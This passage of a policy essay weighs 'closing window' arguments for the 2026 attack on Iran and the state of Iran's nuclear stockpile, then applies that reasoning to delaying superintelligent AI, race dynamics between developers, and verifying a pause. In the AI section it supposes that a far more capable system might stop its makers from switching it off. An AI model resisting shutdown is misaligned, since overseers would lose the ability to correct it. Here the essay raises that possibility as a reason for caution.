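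He also argued that the window for action was closing. Since June 2025, he wrote, Iran had massively expanded its missile production in order to overwhelm air defences and "provide a shield" while it rebuilt its nuclear programme. This describes strategic immunity, though he didn't use the term. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli legal group, goes further in *The Legality of the Joint Kinetic Operation* (2026). It argues that a "Last Window of Opportunity" satisfied the Caroline standard because intelligence had confirmed that Iran's breakout capacity was zero. Breakout usually means the time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

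### Objections and replies

Brian Finucane, who used to help draft such letters for the American government, rejects nearly all of this in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*. He argues that appealing to an ongoing conflict confuses two bodies of law. Whether an armed conflict exists determines which rules govern the fighting, not whether a state may start fighting again. Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict since 2014, but this did not make Russia's later invasion lawful. The United States had itself announced a ceasefire with Iran in June 2025.

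Another essay in Just Security, about the Israeli attack of June 2025, defends the ongoing-conflict view as a better description of events than anticipatory self-defence. Iran had fired missiles at Israel the year before, so the view is more persuasive for that attack than for an American attack eight months after a ceasefire. But if the view is right, the closing window hardly matters, because a state already fighting a lawful war of self-defence does not need to prove that each attack is its last chance.

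Finucane also complains that the American letter names no Iranian armed attack on Israel. It lists attacks by groups that Iran supports without explaining why those attacks count as Iran's own. Any right to respond to the hostage crisis of 1979 expired long ago. *The Limits of Coercion*, a 2026 article in an Iranian university journal, similarly argues, about the 2025 war, that being close to having a bomb does not amount to an armed attack. Finucane also quotes the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, who resigned on 17 March 2026 and wrote that Iran had posed "no imminent threat".

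Finucane's strongest objection is about necessity. American and Iranian negotiators had held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with Grossi advising them on inspections, and the Omani mediators expected technical discussions the following week. Finucane cites reports that the attack came when it did because there was an opportunity to kill Khamenei.

If those reports are right, the closing window was a chance to kill one man. Armed forces often have brief opportunities to hit a target easily, and losing one is different from losing the last chance to avert a threat. Fair Observer notes that the UN Secretary-General thought the attack had also squandered a chance for diplomacy.

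Some lawyers defend the attack. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) finds three separate legal grounds for it and treats whether it made strategic sense as a different question. Another article in Just Security notes that many governments reacted more equivocally than international lawyers did, and asks whether the orthodox law fits the dangers states face. This is worth asking, but a government may keep quiet because it depends on American protection, so its silence is weak evidence of what it thinks the law is.

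### What is left of Iran's nuclear programme

Nobody outside Iran knows for certain what has happened to its enriched uranium, partly because of the attacks. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent (weapons-grade is about 90 per cent) when the bombing began in 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this themselves. A year later, the agency could not say how much was left, where it was or whether Iran was enriching more.

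Grossi has said that the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the agency and Western governments believe most of it survived the 2025 bombing. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran refused to discuss a return to inspections while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. Since June 2025 the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power station, which uses low-enriched Russian fuel.

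The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials have said that the country no longer enriches uranium. Iran might have had a bomb by now if nobody had attacked.

The evidence that a window was closing in February 2026 is much weaker. Hall and Schneid (2026) report that the American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, told senators in written testimony that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since June 2025. According to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn't address foreign threats to US elections* (2026), she left this out when she spoke to the senators and said that Iran was "trying to recover". The nuclear window was not closing if the written version is right, and may have been if the spoken version is, though a country trying to recover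 from severe damage can be years from immunity. Neither version fits well with a breakout capacity of zero.

There are signs that Iran has responded as Iraq did. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) summarises newspaper reports from July that Iran had concentrated centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in a fortified complex under Pickaxe Mountain. American intelligence agencies also think the new Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is much keener on a bomb than his father, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Much of the intelligence about his views dates from before the war, so it does not show that the attack changed his mind. But the attack killed his father, which helped put him in charge.

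In 2025 President Trump said that the bombing had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites. By July 2026 he was promising to bomb another site, Pickaxe Mountain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). The two governments had signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but in November talks were stalled and they were still exchanging strikes, as ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported. Later that month Trump again said the mountain would be the target if the United States resumed its attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*.

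Years earlier, in an opinion piece about Iran, Braut-Hegghammer had asked what a government would do with the time gained by an attack. She saw only three options (more attacks, containment or regime change) and thought all three had gone badly in Iraq.

Supporters of the attacks can reply that gaining time is valuable even if a government has to attack repeatedly to do it. That may be so, but it is a different argument from the one about a last chance, and it involves more deaths. The worked example counts 1,000 deaths from a single attack. Finucane, writing within weeks of the 2026 attack, put the dead at over a thousand, including about 170 people, mostly children, in a school that American missiles hit. A government that expects to attack every year or two has to count the deaths from all the attacks. It also has to ask whether the attacks are changing the enemy's mind. In July, American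 analysts thought they were not, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

### What window closes if AI is delayed

Delaying superintelligent AI usually doesn't remove the last chance to act the way fortifying a weapons site does. If it arrives in 2045 instead of 2035, a pandemic in 2050 will be no harder to prevent. The delay matters because a pandemic or a war might come in the ten years between.

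Background risk accumulates during a delay, a real drawback that optimal-delay models weigh against the gain in safety. Over ten years, a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to about 1 per cent, and a risk of 1 per cent a year to nearly 10 per cent. But if no catastrophe happens, people can still launch the AI in 2045, probably with a better idea of whether it is safe. The chance of losing the later option is therefore roughly 1 to 10 per cent, far below the near certainty that talk of a last chance suggests.

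People can also use the time to reduce the background risk. Vaccination and surveillance had eradicated smallpox by 1980. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, thanks partly to arms control treaties. In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics. Governments can still leave treaties, and a vaccine for a new disease may come too late for many people. But these measures are useful as long as they make waiting safer, and they keep their value even if AI turns out to be no help.

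In biology, waiting can sometimes lose the last chance to act, because once many people know how to make a dangerous pathogen, nobody can take that knowledge back. This is a good reason to act early on the sale of synthetic genetic material, for example, but not to hurry an AI launch, since a more capable AI might spread the same knowledge.

The choice between launching an AI system and waiting is also more lopsided than most choices about war, because a launch might be impossible to reverse. A country can recover from a terrible war, but nobody could undo a launch that killed everyone. Even if a launch killed nobody at first, a system much more capable than its makers might stop them from switching it off, leaving them unable to act on what they later learned about its faults. Such a system has the strongest claim in this debate to strategic immunity. The chance that might be lost is the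 chance to prevent a dangerous launch, so the closing-window argument favours caution here.

A delay usually leaves the choice open. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend some gene-splicing experiments because they were unsure of the dangers. They met the next year at Asilomar, in California, and the work soon resumed under safety rules. Delay still does permanent harm to people who die waiting for cures, but others survive to change the policy.

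### When a pause fails

The opposing case is that an AI pause would, in practice, go less smoothly than the one in 1974. Few laboratories were doing the work then, and there was little money in it, whereas AI companies have enormous sums at stake. If the most careful developers stop, others may carry on. Computers will keep improving in the meantime, so a developer who breaks the pause might advance very suddenly. Researchers may also learn little about the safety of systems that nobody is allowed to build, which would make waiting much less useful. A temporary pause could also become the permanent ban that Bostrom warns about.

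The worry about a less careful developer is the best version of the closing-window argument for AI, because an option really might disappear. Suppose a careful developer could launch today with a 5 per cent transition risk, or in two years with a 3 per cent risk. A careless rival's launch would carry a 20 per cent risk. If *r* is the chance that the rival goes first during the pause, and whoever launches first settles the matter, the total risk from pausing is

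3 + 17*r* per cent.

This is below 5 per cent only if *r* is less than about 12 per cent. If a determined rival is close behind, the careful developer might make everyone safer by launching now.

The case for going first depends largely on the assumption that the first launch settles the matter. Going first helps only if the careful developer's AI can stop the careless developer's AI or make it harmless. If it can't, and the rival launches anyway, the world runs both risks, which together come to 24 per cent if they are independent.

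The figures also come from the developer, which has a motive to see itself as the more careful of the two. Its rival may have made the same calculation in its own favor. If so, each hurries because of the other, which makes both launches more dangerous. Similarly, Germany's generals in 1914 were right that Russia was rearming, but Russia was doing so partly because it feared Germany.

A pause that binds both developers avoids this, as long as each can tell whether the other is complying. Inspectors would probably have to watch the large data centres where companies train their systems. The record in Iran is partly encouraging. Before the bombing, the agency's inspectors had verified nearly all of the most dangerous uranium it believed Iran to have. But they had also complained for years that Iran was not accounting for nuclear material at undeclared sites, and they lost almost all access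 once the attacks began. An agreement to pause AI would be vulnerable in the same ways, and a government that threatened to bomb its rival's data centres might lose the inspections it needed to judge whether bombing was necessary.
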